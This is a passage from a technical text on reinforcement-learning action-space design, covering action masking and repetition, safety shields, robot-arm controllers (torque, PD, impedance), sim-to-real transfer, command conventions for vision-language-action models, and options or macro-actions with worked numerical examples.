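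"Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning" found that deleting actions lowered scores in Doom, a shooting game, but was an important step towards making StarCraft II and the puzzle game Obstacle Tower learnable. Making continuous controls discrete clearly helped. Merging button combinations into single actions made little difference to scores, and the list of actions quickly becomes too long in games with many buttons. The paper recommends starting with only the necessary actions, making all controls discrete, and restoring deleted actions once the agent can learn.

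Discrete settings reduce precision. If a steering control runs from −1 to 1, five evenly spaced settings are 0.5 apart. An agent that needs 0.25 will be off by at least 0.25, though it could alternate between two settings and weave down the road. Adding settings reduces the error but increases the number of possible actions. A robot arm with six joints and five settings per joint has $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible commands.

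One remedy is to choose a setting for each joint separately, which takes only 30 network outputs. Huang and Ontañón did the same with the parts of a μRTS command. Their largest map allowed more than three billion combinations, but the network had only 1,188 outputs. However, the policy chooses each part independently in any given state, so it cannot randomise between "left and jump" and "right and duck" without sometimes producing "left and duck". The network can still represent any policy that always makes the same choice in the same state.

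Discrete actions are also easier to mask. The masked version of a popular learning algorithm in Stable-Baselines3 Contrib, an open-source library, accepts several kinds of discrete action but no continuous ones.

### Repeating an action

A designer can also have the agent decide less often. Agents that play Atari games usually repeat each chosen action for a fixed number of frames, often four. Consecutive frames differ so little that an agent choosing an action at every frame would need more frames to learn the same policy.

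Repeating actions limits how fast the agent can react. Suppose an obstacle becomes visible 10 frames before it hits and dodging takes 5 frames, so the agent must start within 5. If it chooses a new action every $k$ frames, it may wait $k-1$ frames for its next choice. With $k = 4$ the longest wait is 3 frames, so it can always dodge. With $k = 10$ the wait ranges from 0 to 9 frames, and any wait over 5 is too long. If obstacles appear at random moments, an agent that can only react to them will be hit four times in ten, however long it trains.

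Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *TempoRL*, let the agent learn how long to repeat each action. It first picks an action $a$, and then a number of steps $j$ up to some maximum. The estimated value of that second choice is

$$Q(s, j \mid a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \gamma^i R_{t+i+1} + \gamma^j Q(S_{t+j}, A_{t+j})\right]$$

The agent also learns from every shorter stretch inside a repetition. Seven steps of the same action contain 28 stretches, counting the full one. The agent can always choose $j = 1$, so every original policy is still available to it and the restriction loss is zero.

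On a small grid with a cliff, these agents learned to reach the goal without fail about 12 times faster than ordinary Q-learning did. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the standard agent made about 25 crossings, while the new one came close to the maximum of 34. In Q\*bert, the new agent trailed the standard one for the first million steps, then overtook it.

Biedenkapp and colleagues also chose pendulum balancing as a task where repetition should hurt, since an agent that keeps pushing the same way will usually overshoot. Their method scored 0.88 to 0.90 on a normalised measure of learning speed, against 0.92 without repetition. An earlier method, which chose the repetition length without considering which action it was repeating, scored only 0.24 when it could repeat up to 20 times. An extra choice can therefore slow learning even when it removes none of the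 existing actions. The Atari results are also limited because those agents still had a fixed four-frame repeat, so their shortest action lasted four frames.

### Shields

A shield is a mask that blocks actions judged unsafe using a formal model. The designer lists the states that must never occur. Working backwards from these, a program uses the model to add every state from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding the states already listed, and repeats this until there are no more to add. While the agent acts, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a listed state.

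Suppose a robot is rolling towards a ledge. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, and it then moves that many squares. From a speed of 3, it needs $2 + 1 = 3$ squares to stop. If it is moving at speed 2 with 6 squares left, the shield lets it speed up, because it will move 3 squares and still have the 3 it needs to stop. With 5 squares left, the shield blocks the same action, because only 2 would remain.

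Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes work only on every other step. Stopping from speed 3 then takes at least $2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6$ squares. The shield still lets the robot speed up with 6 squares left, and the robot goes over the ledge. A less dramatic mistake is to model a wet floor when the floor is dry. The shield then requires at least 9 squares before it lets the robot speed up, so the robot always misses a deadline that it can meet only by going faster.

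Designers sometimes cannot work out the mask in advance. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of building design, where checking whether a single change is permissible may take extensive simulation. They object to the usual fallback, penalizing impermissible actions, because it treats permissibility like a noisy reward when it is a fixed yes-or-no fact that one attempt reveals.

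They propose learning the mask instead. They assume that an action's validity depends on a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that each attempt reveals this sum exactly. An algorithm that never tries an action it could have ruled out then makes at most $d$ failed attempts, however many states and actions there are. This could work well when a failed attempt means a rejected building plan, but not for a robot at a ledge, where even one failure is unacceptable.

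### Checks before deleting an action

1. Find out whether the action is impossible or merely unwise. Blocking an impossible action costs nothing if it has no effect. Blocking an unwise one needs a proof or a test. *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* (2025) uses a theorem about optimal moves to justify forcing the agent to take out a car that matches the current colour.

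2. Look for rare states where the action is essential. Opening a door is useless almost everywhere, so a designer who counts how often it helps may delete it. A mask that depends on the state can block it elsewhere and keep it at doors.

3. Make sure the agent always has at least one good action left. Two masks can each be safe alone and block everything together. In the paint shop, one rule may require the agent to take a car out while another requires it to put one in. Stappert and colleagues solve this by giving one rule priority.

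4. Train an agent with the full action list on a small version of the task, and compare the best returns. Repeat the comparison when prices, equipment or the reward change. The unmasked agent may need much more training, so a low score early on does not show that the deleted actions were useless.

5. Test the trained agent under the conditions it will meet in use. If the mask will not be available then, remove it for the test. If it will be, check that the testing software applies it. Stable-Baselines3 Contrib warns that its masked agents need special evaluation functions.

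If the restriction hurts performance but the agent cannot learn without it, the designer can lift it gradually. *Growing Action Spaces*, an early example by Synnaeve, Farquhar and colleagues, starts with a small set of actions and enlarges it during training. The agents learn values for several sets at once and carry over what they learned with the smaller sets to the larger ones. This worked on simple control tasks and on controlling groups of units in StarCraft.

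## Choosing what a robot policy commands: torque, position or stiffness

A robot arm's policy outputs a few numbers many times a second, and the designer decides what those numbers mean. They could be torques (the turning forces the motors apply at the joints), target angles for the joints, or a target position for the hand along with how stiffly the arm should hold it there. The motors need torques, so a fixed formula, called the controller, converts the policy's output into them.

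The controller usually runs much faster than the policy. In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the policies chose an action 20 times a second and the controllers sent new torques 500 times a second. Each action therefore covered 25 torque commands, and the controller computed each command using how the arm had moved so far.

### From action to torque

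The simplest choice needs no controller, because the policy's action $a$ is the torque itself:

$$\tau = a$$

When the policy commands torque, the designer builds in almost no knowledge beyond the motors' limits, so the policy has to learn how heavy the arm is and how the motion of one joint pulls on the others.

More often, the policy gives a target angle $q_{\text{des}}$ for each joint, and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller computes the torque:

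$$\tau = k_p(q_{\text{des}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle and $\dot q$ its speed. The first term acts like a spring and the second like a damper. If the gain $k_p$ is 50 newton metres (Nm) per radian, a joint at rest 0.1 radian from its target gets 5 Nm, and the torque falls as the joint gets closer. The designer has built in the idea that joints should settle at their targets, and has chosen how firmly. The formula doesn't account for weight, so if it takes 5 Nm to hold the arm up, the arm sags 0.1 radian below its target. A velocity controller similarly applies a torque of $k_v(\dot q_{\text{des}} - \dot q)$.

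An inverse-dynamics controller adds a model of the arm:

$$\tau = M(q)\big[k_p(q_{\text{des}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q\big] + c(q,\dot q) + g(q)$$

The matrix $M$ describes how hard the arm is to accelerate in its current posture, $c$ covers the forces caused by its motion, and $g$ is gravity. The spring and damper now set an acceleration, and the model supplies the torque that produces it, so the policy no longer has to learn the arm's dynamics.

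The policy can also command the hand, which roboticists call the end effector. The controller computes a force that pulls the hand towards a target pose $x_{\text{des}}$ (a position and an orientation) and converts it into joint torques:

$$F = K(x_{\text{des}} - x) - D\,\dot x, \qquad \tau = J(q)^\top F$$

The Jacobian $J$ describes how the hand moves when each joint moves, so this formula contains the geometry of the arm's links and joints (its kinematics). If the hand is half a metre from a joint, a 20-newton push at right angles to the arm takes a torque of $0.5 \times 20 = 10$ Nm at that joint. Martín-Martín and colleagues also include the arm's inertia, so that the policy can command accelerations of the hand without learning how the arm's mass affects them.

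This last formula is a form of impedance control. The stiffness $K$ determines how strongly the hand resists when something pushes it off target. Suppose a policy has to press on a table with 20 newtons. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, it puts the target 10 cm below the surface. If the table turns out to be 2 cm higher than expected, the force rises to only 24 newtons. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the target is 1 cm below the surface, and the same 2 cm error raises the force to 60 newtons.

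With fixed impedance, the designer chooses $K$ and $D$ once, whereas variable impedance makes them part of the action. The policy can then make the robot soft towards the table and stiff along its surface. It also has more to learn, because it must choose a stiffness for each of six directions of movement and rotation.

Another possibility is to let the controller adjust its own stiffness. Ulmer, Aljalbout and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robotic Manipulation Skills Using an Adaptive Force-Impedance Action Space*, use the rule

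$$\dot K = \beta\,|\epsilon| - \gamma$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how far the arm is from following its command. Stiffness grows while the error is large and drains away otherwise, which saves energy. In three simulated tasks, this controller learned faster than the alternatives. It also spares the designer an energy penalty in the reward. But Ulmer and colleagues chose the constants by experiment, so the designer still decides how to trade accuracy against energy, only now in the controller.

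### Torques the policy cannot reach

Suppose the PD controller above has a gain of 50 Nm per radian, and the designer limits each target to within 0.2 radian of the joint's current angle. While the joint is at rest, the policy can produce at most $50 \times 0.2 = 10$ Nm. It can therefore never turn a stuck valve in the hand's grip that needs 15 Nm, even if the motor is capable of 40 Nm. If turning the valve is the only source of reward, the restriction loss is the full value of the task.

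Raising the gain to 75 or the limit to 0.3 radian would give exactly 15 Nm. The higher gain would also make the arm stiffer, so a person who pushed the joint 0.1 radian off target would feel 7.5 Nm of resistance instead of 5 Nm.

The designer could instead measure the limit from the previous target. While the joint is stuck, its target can move ahead by 0.2 radian per decision, so the torque can reach 20 Nm by the second decision. The policy can turn the valve, but the controller may still be pushing hard when the valve gives way.

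The PD formula itself rules out no torque. To get a torque $\tau$, the policy can ask for

$$q_{\text{des}} = q + \frac{\tau + k_d\,\dot q}{k_p}$$

To produce 15 Nm at rest, the policy sets a target angle 0.3 radian ahead of the joint's current angle, which only a limit set by the designer would prevent. Position control also allows some behaviour that a slow torque policy cannot produce, because the controller keeps correcting the torque between decisions. *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL* (Peng and van de Panne, 2017) trained simulated animals with 15, 30, 60 or 120 decisions a second. Lowering the rate hurt performance more with torque commands than with target angles or velocities.

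Limits of this kind have prevented policies from learning in experiments. Martín-Martín and colleagues gave one set of policies a fixed low stiffness, which never learned to open a door because they could not overcome its friction. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes an experiment that multiplied the torque limits of simulated walkers by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Higher limits led to higher rewards, and below a certain threshold the walkers could not walk at all. However, high limits can produce unnatural movement, so the paper suggests starting with a high limit and lowering it during training.

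### What the early comparisons found

Peng and van de Panne's main experiment had a two-dimensional biped, dog and raptor imitate seven reference motions. Each policy commanded torques, target angles, target velocities or the activation of simulated muscles. Policies that commanded target angles learned fastest on five of the seven motions, and torque policies finished among the worst on all seven. The differences were small for the seven-link biped and larger for the dog and raptor, which had about twenty links. Muscle policies often learned slowest and needed about 50 hours of tuning for each motion, but they produced the most natural movement.

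The reward measured how closely the animals matched reference poses and velocities. Peng and van de Panne argue that this gives little advantage to policies that command positions or velocities, because the hard part is balance and foot placement, about which the reference motion provides little information. They also report that the dog's jittery torque policy coped surprisingly well with bumpy ground. They suspect that the jitter kept the dog's trunk from staying on the ground long enough to trigger the fall detector.

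Torque control can outperform position control when there is no motion to imitate. *Learning to Locomote* compared torques and target angles on standard simulated walkers, which are rewarded for moving forward and get a bonus for staying upright. Policies that commanded target angles often learned faster at first but could end with lower rewards. Such a policy can stand still and collect the bonus by repeating the same target angles. Position control leaves the rewards for standing and walking unchanged but makes standing much easier to discover. The benchmarks may also explain part of the result, because their designers had tuned them for torque control. In imitation tasks, by contrast, a reference motion can supply default angles, so the policy only needs to learn corrections to them.

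The evidence on hopping robots is mixed. *Implicit Kinematic Policies* (Ganapathi, Florence and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which torque commands beat joint PD control on a real hopping robot. Martín-Martín and colleagues describe a hopping study in which a policy that commanded torques directly did worse than one that set a target posture and feedback gains.

*A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* (Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma, 2019) tested a simulated seven-joint robot arm on three tasks: hammering in a nail, putting a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance, and pushing a tall block without tipping it over. Each set-up used one of two standard algorithms, PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience, or SAC, which also reuses older experience. The table gives the millions of training steps each set-up needed to reach 80 per cent on the task's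 measure (success, nail depth or progress towards the goal).

| Task and algorithm | Hand impedance | Inverse dynamics | Joint PD | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering, PPO | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Peg, PPO | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Pushing, PPO | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Hammering, SAC | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.077 | 0.145 |
| Peg, SAC | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Pushing, SAC | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.90 | Not within 5 |

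Impedance control was fastest every time, though only slightly faster than joint PD in the pushing task with PPO. Varin and colleagues explain that the set of hand poses that put a peg in a hole is simple compared with the complicated set of joint angles that do so. The rewards in these tasks also depended mostly on the positions of tools and objects, which a hand command affects directly.

Even the torque policies had considerable help. Varin and colleagues turned gravity off for hammering and peg insertion, compensated for it in pushing, and scaled each joint's torque by the mass the joint had to move. When gravity was on and uncompensated, the torque policies learned none of the tasks.

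Martín-Martín and colleagues tested what adjustable stiffness adds. They trained a simulated Panda arm on three tasks with increasing amounts of contact, using five random seeds for each action space.

In the first task, the hand had to pass through four points in the air. Every type of command worked except torques and a fixed low stiffness. Martín-Martín and colleagues then added an energy penalty and trained the successful policies further. The hand controllers with medium and high fixed stiffness became unstable, whereas policies that could adjust the hand's stiffness saved energy and still completed the path. Rewarding low energy use therefore works only if the policy has actions that can save energy.

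The second task was to open a door to 60 degrees. Policies that commanded the hand with medium, high or adjustable stiffness achieved close to full success. Those that commanded joint velocities reached at most 75 per cent success, and those that commanded joint torques or positions failed. Policies with a fixed medium stiffness learned faster than those with an adjustable one because the designers had already picked a value that suited the door.

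Adjustable stiffness helped most in the third task, wiping a table of unknown height. Policies with adjustable stiffness wiped the most and pressed with an average force of 28 newtons, below the robot's 40-newton payload. Policies with other action spaces either pressed harder or pressed too lightly to wipe. On a real robot, the best policy from simulation wiped at least three quarters of a painted line in eight of ten trials. In one of the two failures, the arm moved abruptly and triggered a safety stop.

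### Success in simulation, failure on the robot

Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, tested transfer to a real robot much more thoroughly. They trained 250 agents with 13 action spaces to reach for a point or push a box, and ran the best three policies of each kind on a real Panda arm. These are some of their success rates, in per cent:

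| Command | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 100 | 6 | 87 | 4 |
| Joint position relative to current | 100 | 86 | 99 | 48 |
| Joint velocity | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Joint torque | 100 | 64 | 40 | Not run |
| Hand position | 99 | 25 | 100 | 57 |
| Hand velocity | 100 | 43 | 99 | 73 |

Torque policies learned the reaching task fastest in simulation. For the pushing task, every torque policy was too jerky or aggressive to run safely near a table, even after Aljalbout and colleagues tried adding penalties and raising the decision rate.

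Joint-position policies commanded sudden jumps that exceeded the real robot's motion limits at every step. The real robot had a filter and a rate limiter to smooth them, but the simulation did not, because adding the rate limiter there badly harmed learning. The real arm therefore moved differently from the simulated arm the policy was trained on. These safeguards alter velocity commands and small relative changes less.

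Aljalbout and colleagues got their best transfer from joint velocities, whereas Martín-Martín and colleagues found that joint-space policies failed to transfer and hand-based ones did much better. These results are compatible because the studies tested different kinds of transfer, and each approach could help with a different kind. Martín-Martín and colleagues moved policies from a Panda to a simulated Sawyer, which has different links, so the same joint angles put the hand somewhere else. Aljalbout and colleagues moved policies from a simulated Panda to a real one, which has the same geometry but responds differently. They also converted hand commands into joint velocities first, and none of their 13 action spaces let the policy set its own stiffness.

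### Absolute and relative commands in newer models

More recent work often concerns vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands. Engineers usually train them to imitate demonstrations by outputting position commands. These can be absolute, such as "put the joint at 1.2 radians", or relative, such as "move it 0.05 radians". In the safety evaluation *Beyond Behaviour* (2026), GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA output relative commands, and X-VLA outputs absolute ones.

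In the largest comparison, relative commands outperformed absolute ones on average. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, trained more than 500 models and ran over 13,000 trials on real robots. Relative commands raised average scores by 8 to 15 points, depending on the type of model and whether it commanded the hand or the joints. But in a two-armed task, one type of model scored about the same with absolute joint commands (74.7) as with relative ones (74.6).

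Performance also depends on what the commands are relative to. These models predict commands in chunks, in this case 60 commands covering two seconds. If every prediction is 0.1 mm too far and each command is relative to the one before it, the errors add up to 6 mm by the end of the chunk. If each command is instead relative to the robot's position at the start of the chunk, the last target is off by only 0.1 mm. The second method scored more than 10 per cent better on average. Relative commands also worked best when the robot carried out a shorter part of each chunk before the model predicted again.

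In *From Foundation to Application* (2026), switching from absolute to relative joint commands also raised average success, from 33.7 to 55.0 per cent. One possible explanation, from *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025), is that relative commands cluster around zero in every dataset, while the average absolute command differs between datasets.

*Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) nonetheless recommends absolute joint angles for factories, because they are precise and repeatable and need no conversion from hand poses to joint angles. The alternative it considers is relative hand commands, which differ both in being relative and in controlling the hand instead of the joints, so the recommendation is little evidence about relative joint commands. *H-VLA* (2026) uses both conventions, with absolute key poses and relative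 movements between frames.

It is less clear whether a policy should command the hand or the joints. Feng and colleagues found joint commands better overall on a single type of robot, especially with plenty of data and training. Hand commands did relatively better when a model had to work on several robots or started from a pretrained model. In *From Foundation to Application*, the averages were nearly equal, at 56.0 for the hand and 55.0 for the joints, but joint commands were much better for scanning a barcode and hand commands were much better for scooping rice.

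These results come from imitation learning, where demonstrations already show how hard and how fast to move. An agent that has to learn this by trial and error may need a different action space.

### Choosing for a new robot

The engineer first lists the largest forces the task needs, converts them to joint torques with the Jacobian, and compares those torques with what the controller can produce within its limits. This calculation would have exposed the valve problem before any training.

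For a single robot that makes little contact with its surroundings, joint velocities or relative joint targets are a reasonable default. If the robot must press on things whose position is uncertain, impedance control is worth the extra modelling. A fixed stiffness is enough if one value suits the whole task, as it did with the door. Otherwise the policy or the controller must be able to change it. Hand commands make more sense if the policy must later run on a different robot.

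These controllers depend on accurate measurements of the arm. Ganapathi and colleagues point out that small constant errors in a cheap robot's joint sensors can become complicated errors in the hand's pose. Their method gives the network each candidate action as both joint angles and hand poses, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them. The method can also learn to correct for such sensor errors.

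The engineer can then train policies with two or three candidate action spaces on a short version of the task and try them early on the real robot. Success in simulation is not enough to choose between them, since nearly all the action spaces Aljalbout and colleagues tested had success rates of at least 97 per cent on simulated reaching.

If a policy sends its largest allowed command for long stretches, the limit may be too tight. The engineer can double the limit in simulation and retrain. If the score rises, the old limit was reducing performance. A policy that stands still and collects a survival bonus needs a different remedy, such as the wider range of starting poses that *Learning to Locomote* used.

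If the commands swing back and forth at every step, the action space probably allows jumps too large for the robot to follow. A penalty for jerky motion may help, but Aljalbout and colleagues found such penalties very difficult to tune. A more direct way to limit the jumps is to use relative commands with a small maximum step, provided the task doesn't need faster motion.

When a policy works in simulation but fails on the robot, the engineer can record its commands on the real arm and replay them in the simulator. If the two arms follow different paths, the problem is in the controller or the model of the arm, and more training in the same simulator is unlikely to help. In Aljalbout and colleagues' reaching task, the paths differed by 0.03 radian when the policy commanded joint velocities and by 0.52 radian when it commanded torques.

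## Adding multi-step actions by hand

A robot's controller turns each command from the policy into many torques. Similarly, a designer can give the agent higher-level actions, such as "fetch the key" or "go to the doorway", that each take several steps. The agent still has to learn when to choose each one, and the reward stays the same.

### What an option contains

The simplest multi-step choice is a macro-action, a fixed sequence of primitive actions such as "forward, forward, turn left". It runs to the end whatever happens on the way. An option can react to events. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, build an option from three parts:

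- a start set, the states in which the agent may choose the option
- a policy, which picks the primitive actions while the option runs
- an ending rule, which gives the probability that the option stops in each state it enters

In the key-and-door puzzle, the option "fetch the key" could start in any state where the agent doesn't have the key. Following the option's policy, the agent walks to the key and picks it up, which ends the option. The designer can also add a time limit so that the agent can choose again if it gets stuck.

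The ability to react matters when actions can fail. Sutton and colleagues use a grid of four rooms in which a move goes in the intended direction only two times in three. A macro-action of three moves up goes as planned about 30 per cent of the time, since $(2/3)^3 \approx 0.30$. An option that heads for a doorway corrects its course after each slip. Some papers also call this kind of option a macro-action.

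### Discounting by duration

Q-learning needs only a small change to handle choices of different lengths. The agent waits until option $o$ ends and then updates its estimate:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps the option took, $r$ is the discounted reward the agent collected during those steps, and $s'$ is the state in which the option ended. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate.

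If a programmer forgets the exponent $k$, the agent's incentives change even though the reward code is correct. Suppose one option takes 8 steps to reach a state worth 5, and another takes 2 steps to reach a state worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the slow option is worth $0.9^8 \times 5 \approx 2.15$ and the quick one $0.9^2 \times 4 = 3.24$. Discounting each option only once gives 4.5 and 3.6 instead, so the agent learns to take the slow option.

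Updating only once per option also wastes experience. According to *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008), most implementations therefore make extra updates while an option runs. For example, the agent can use a step towards one doorway to learn about any other option that would have taken the same step.

### Adding options or replacing actions

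If the designer adds options to the primitive actions, every old policy is still available, so the restriction loss is zero. The best policy may no longer be available if the options replace the primitive actions.

Sutton and colleagues show both cases in their four-room grid, where each room has two options, one leading to each of its hallways. They first gave a planning program an exact model of the grid and put the goal in a hallway. With primitive actions, accurate values spread out from the goal one square per sweep through the states. With only the hallway options, every state had an accurate value after two sweeps.

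They then moved the goal to the middle of a room. The hallway options alone could no longer solve the task completely, because none of them ends there. When the program could also use the primitive actions, its values were nearly correct everywhere by the fourth sweep. In learning experiments with the same goal, agents that had only hallway options started quickly but did worst in the long run, because they reached the goal only when they happened to land on it between hallways. If moves never slipped and no option's path crossed the goal, these agents would never reach it, and the restriction loss would be the full value of the task.

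An agent can recover some lost policies if it is allowed to interrupt an option. At each step, it compares the value of continuing the option with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is worth more. Sutton and colleagues prove that this never makes the agent's policy worse when the values are correct. An agent that has only hallway options can then change direction in the middle of a room.

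The cost of replacing actions grows with time. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, measure it as regret, the reward an agent misses by not following the best policy from the start. For an algorithm that learns with options, they prove a bound with two parts:

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; C\sqrt{n \log n} \;+\; T\,(\rho^* - \rho^*_O)$$

Here $n$ is the number of decisions, $T$ is the number of time steps, and $C$ depends on the task and the options. The best average reward per step is $\rho^*$ overall and $\rho^*_O$ with the options alone. The square-root part is the reward lost while learning, which becomes small per step as experience grows. The other part is a restriction loss, which the agent incurs at every step however long it learns.

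Suppose, leaving out the logarithm, that over $T$ steps an agent loses $50\sqrt{T}$ in reward while learning with primitive actions and $20\sqrt{T}$ with options, but the best policy with options earns 0.01 less per step. After a million steps, the agent with primitive actions has lost 50,000 and the agent with options has lost $20{,}000 + 10{,}000 = 30{,}000$. After nine million steps, both have lost 150,000, and from then on the agent with options has lost more.

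Options can slow learning even when they preserve the best policy. Fruit and Lazaric replaced the four moves on a square grid with four options that each repeat one move up to $m$ times and may stop after any step. The agent still has four choices in each state, so any gain must come from how it moves around. Agents learned faster with these options than with single moves, as long as $m$ was not too large. The best $m$ grew roughly with the square root of the grid's width.

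They also analysed options that always move exactly $m$ steps. The best policy is still available, but an agent may need a long detour to reach the square next to it. No value of $m$ met the condition that guarantees a gain, although fixed-length options could still speed up learning without meeting it.

### How many bad options a good one can pay for

An untrained agent chooses more or less at random, so how soon it first succeeds depends on how many actions it can choose from and how many choices it must get right. Suppose the agent has four actions and only one sequence of six reaches the goal. Six random choices produce that sequence with probability $(1/4)^6$, or 1 in 4,096.

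Now suppose the solution consists of the same three moves done twice, and the designer adds those three moves as a macro-action. The agent then has five actions to choose from and needs to choose correctly only twice, so its chance of success is $(1/5)^2$, or 1 in 25. Counting the ways to mix the macro-action with single moves raises the chance to about 1 in 23. If the designer instead adds ten macro-actions that never fit the solution, the agent must pick the right single move from 14 actions six times in a row, and its chance falls to $(1/14)^6$, about 1 in 7.5 million.

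Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, use this kind of sum to measure how hard a task is to explore. They separately measure how hard it is to learn from experience the agent already has. Each sweep covers every choice in every state and spreads values back from the goal by one choice, so the work is proportional to the number of choices multiplied by the length of the shortest solution.

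| Choices the agent has | Chance of success at random | Learning cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four primitive actions | 1 in 4,096 | $4 \times 6 = 24$ |
| The same, plus one useful macro-action | About 1 in 25 | $5 \times 2 = 10$ |
| The same, plus ten useless macro-actions | About 1 in 7.5 million | $14 \times 6 = 84$ |

A designer who isn't sure which macro-action is useful might offer several. The useful one makes up for 59 useless ones in exploration, because the chance of making two correct choices from 64 options is $(1/64)^2$, again 1 in 4,096. It makes up for only seven in learning, because 12 options at each of two decisions give $12 \times 2 = 24$. This fits Li and colleagues' general result that multi-step actions help exploration more than they help learning from existing experience.

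Li and colleagues also show that multi-step actions help less when a task's solutions are hard to compress. If the solutions from different starting points share many pieces, a few multi-step actions can shorten all of them, just as a program compresses a file by giving repeated phrases short codes. If the solutions look like random strings, no multi-step action fits many of them. Their measure of incompressibility runs from 0 to 1 in tasks where no sequence of actions solves two different states. With four primitive actions, their theorem implies that at about 0.94 or above, every set of multi-step actions makes the task harder to learn.

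In experiments by Li and colleagues, options cut the training needed on a simple grid with incompressibility 0 to less than a thousandth of one per cent of the original. On a two-by-two-by-two Rubik's cube, with incompressibility 0.81, agents still needed 73 per cent of the original training. A program discovered these options, so the results are only indirect evidence about hand-written ones. The researchers also counted any run in which the options made things worse as no change, so their averages could not show harm. Their theory covers only tasks where actions have predictable results and the only reward is at the goal.

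### Why options speed up learning

The same multi-step actions can speed up learning for one goal and slow it down for another. In *Roles of Macro-Actions in Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*, McGovern, Sutton and Fagg (1997) let agents on a small empty grid either move one square at a time or keep going until they hit a wall. The long moves made learning much faster when the goal was at the edge, but slower when it was in the centre.

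McGovern and colleagues suspected two causes and tested them separately. To test the effect of exploration, they had an agent move at random without learning. With the long moves available, it spent most of its time along the walls. It passed an edge goal more often than an agent with only single moves, but the difference was too small to explain how much faster the learning agents had been.

The learning test used one random walk to train two sets of value estimates, so that exploration was identical. One set included the long moves and the other only single steps. After the walk had reached the goal three times, the estimates with long moves contained a route from the start to the goal, while the single-step estimates were above zero in only three squares. A long move that ends at the goal carries the reward back across the whole grid in a single update.

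McGovern and Sutton (1998), in *Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, also measured the two effects separately, in gridworlds and in a simulated robot task. Both effects were significant, and the faster spread of values was again the larger.

Later work casts doubt on how much a modern agent gains from the faster spread of values. Many agents now use experience replay, which means they store their experience and learn from it repeatedly, and this also spreads values quickly. Jong and colleagues compared three agents in a four-room grid. All three learned in the ordinary way for 20 episodes. Then one used replay to learn options that led to the doorways, another used the same amount of replay without options, and the third carried on as before. Both agents that used replay improved sharply over the third.

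Nachum, Tang and colleagues found in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* that exploration explained most of the benefit of hierarchy in four harder tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot walked through mazes or pushed blocks. In their best-performing system, a high-level policy chose a nearby position every ten steps and a low-level policy tried to reach it. Ordinary agents made almost no progress on these tasks.

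They then trained an ordinary agent on a mixture of its own experience and that of the two-level system. Once it also learned from rewards added up over three steps, it nearly matched the two-level system on all four tasks. So the ordinary agent could learn from good experience but couldn't collect it. Two simple exploration methods largely solved this problem, each matching the two-level system on three of the four tasks. One switched at random between an agent that pursued the task and one that walked to random places. The other switched between five agents that all pursued the task.

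These studies are compatible, because McGovern and colleagues used agents that had no way other than options to pass values back over many steps. An agent with replay and multi-step rewards needs options less for this, and benefits from them mainly in exploration. Nachum and colleagues tested learned behaviours rather than hand-written ones, and did not test whether an agent could reuse its behaviours on a new task, where options could be more valuable.

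### How correct options can make exploration worse

Jong and colleagues also tested an agent whose designer supplied perfect options from the start. Four options took the agent by the best route to any of the four doorways, and the agent kept its four primitive moves. The goal was deep inside the last room.

| When and where the agent had the options | Result |
|---|---|
| Never | Ordinary learning |
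| From the start, everywhere | Worst of the four |
| After 20 episodes, everywhere | Ordinary learning at first, then rapid improvement |
| From the start, except in the goal's room | Much faster learning |

The options made exploration worse because the goal was at least five steps from every doorway. Whenever an agent near the goal chose an option, it walked back to a doorway and had to start again. An agent that picks at random among four moves follows a particular five-step path with probability $(1/4)^5$, or 1 in 1,024, if we ignore slips. Adding four options lowers the chance to $(1/8)^5$, or 1 in 32,768. Introducing the options later avoided this problem because by then the agent had some idea of where the goal was.

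When the agents in the four rooms started with optimistic value estimates, which make an agent try everything, the options had no effect. Jong and colleagues even gave one agent an option for walking straight to the goal. The agent learned no faster, because it still had to try every other choice often enough to find out that none was better.

In planning, too, adding multi-step actions does not always help. Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues show in *Decision-theoretic Planning with Temporally Abstract Actions* that whether they speed up value iteration, the method of repeated sweeps, depends on the initial estimates. Suppose every state starts with an estimate of 10, there is no reward nearby, and the discount rate is 0.9. After one sweep, a primitive action has a value of 9 and a five-step option has a value of $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 5.9$. Value iteration keeps the higher value, so the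 state's estimate falls to 9, just as it would without the option. If the estimates start too low instead, the option can raise them in large jumps.

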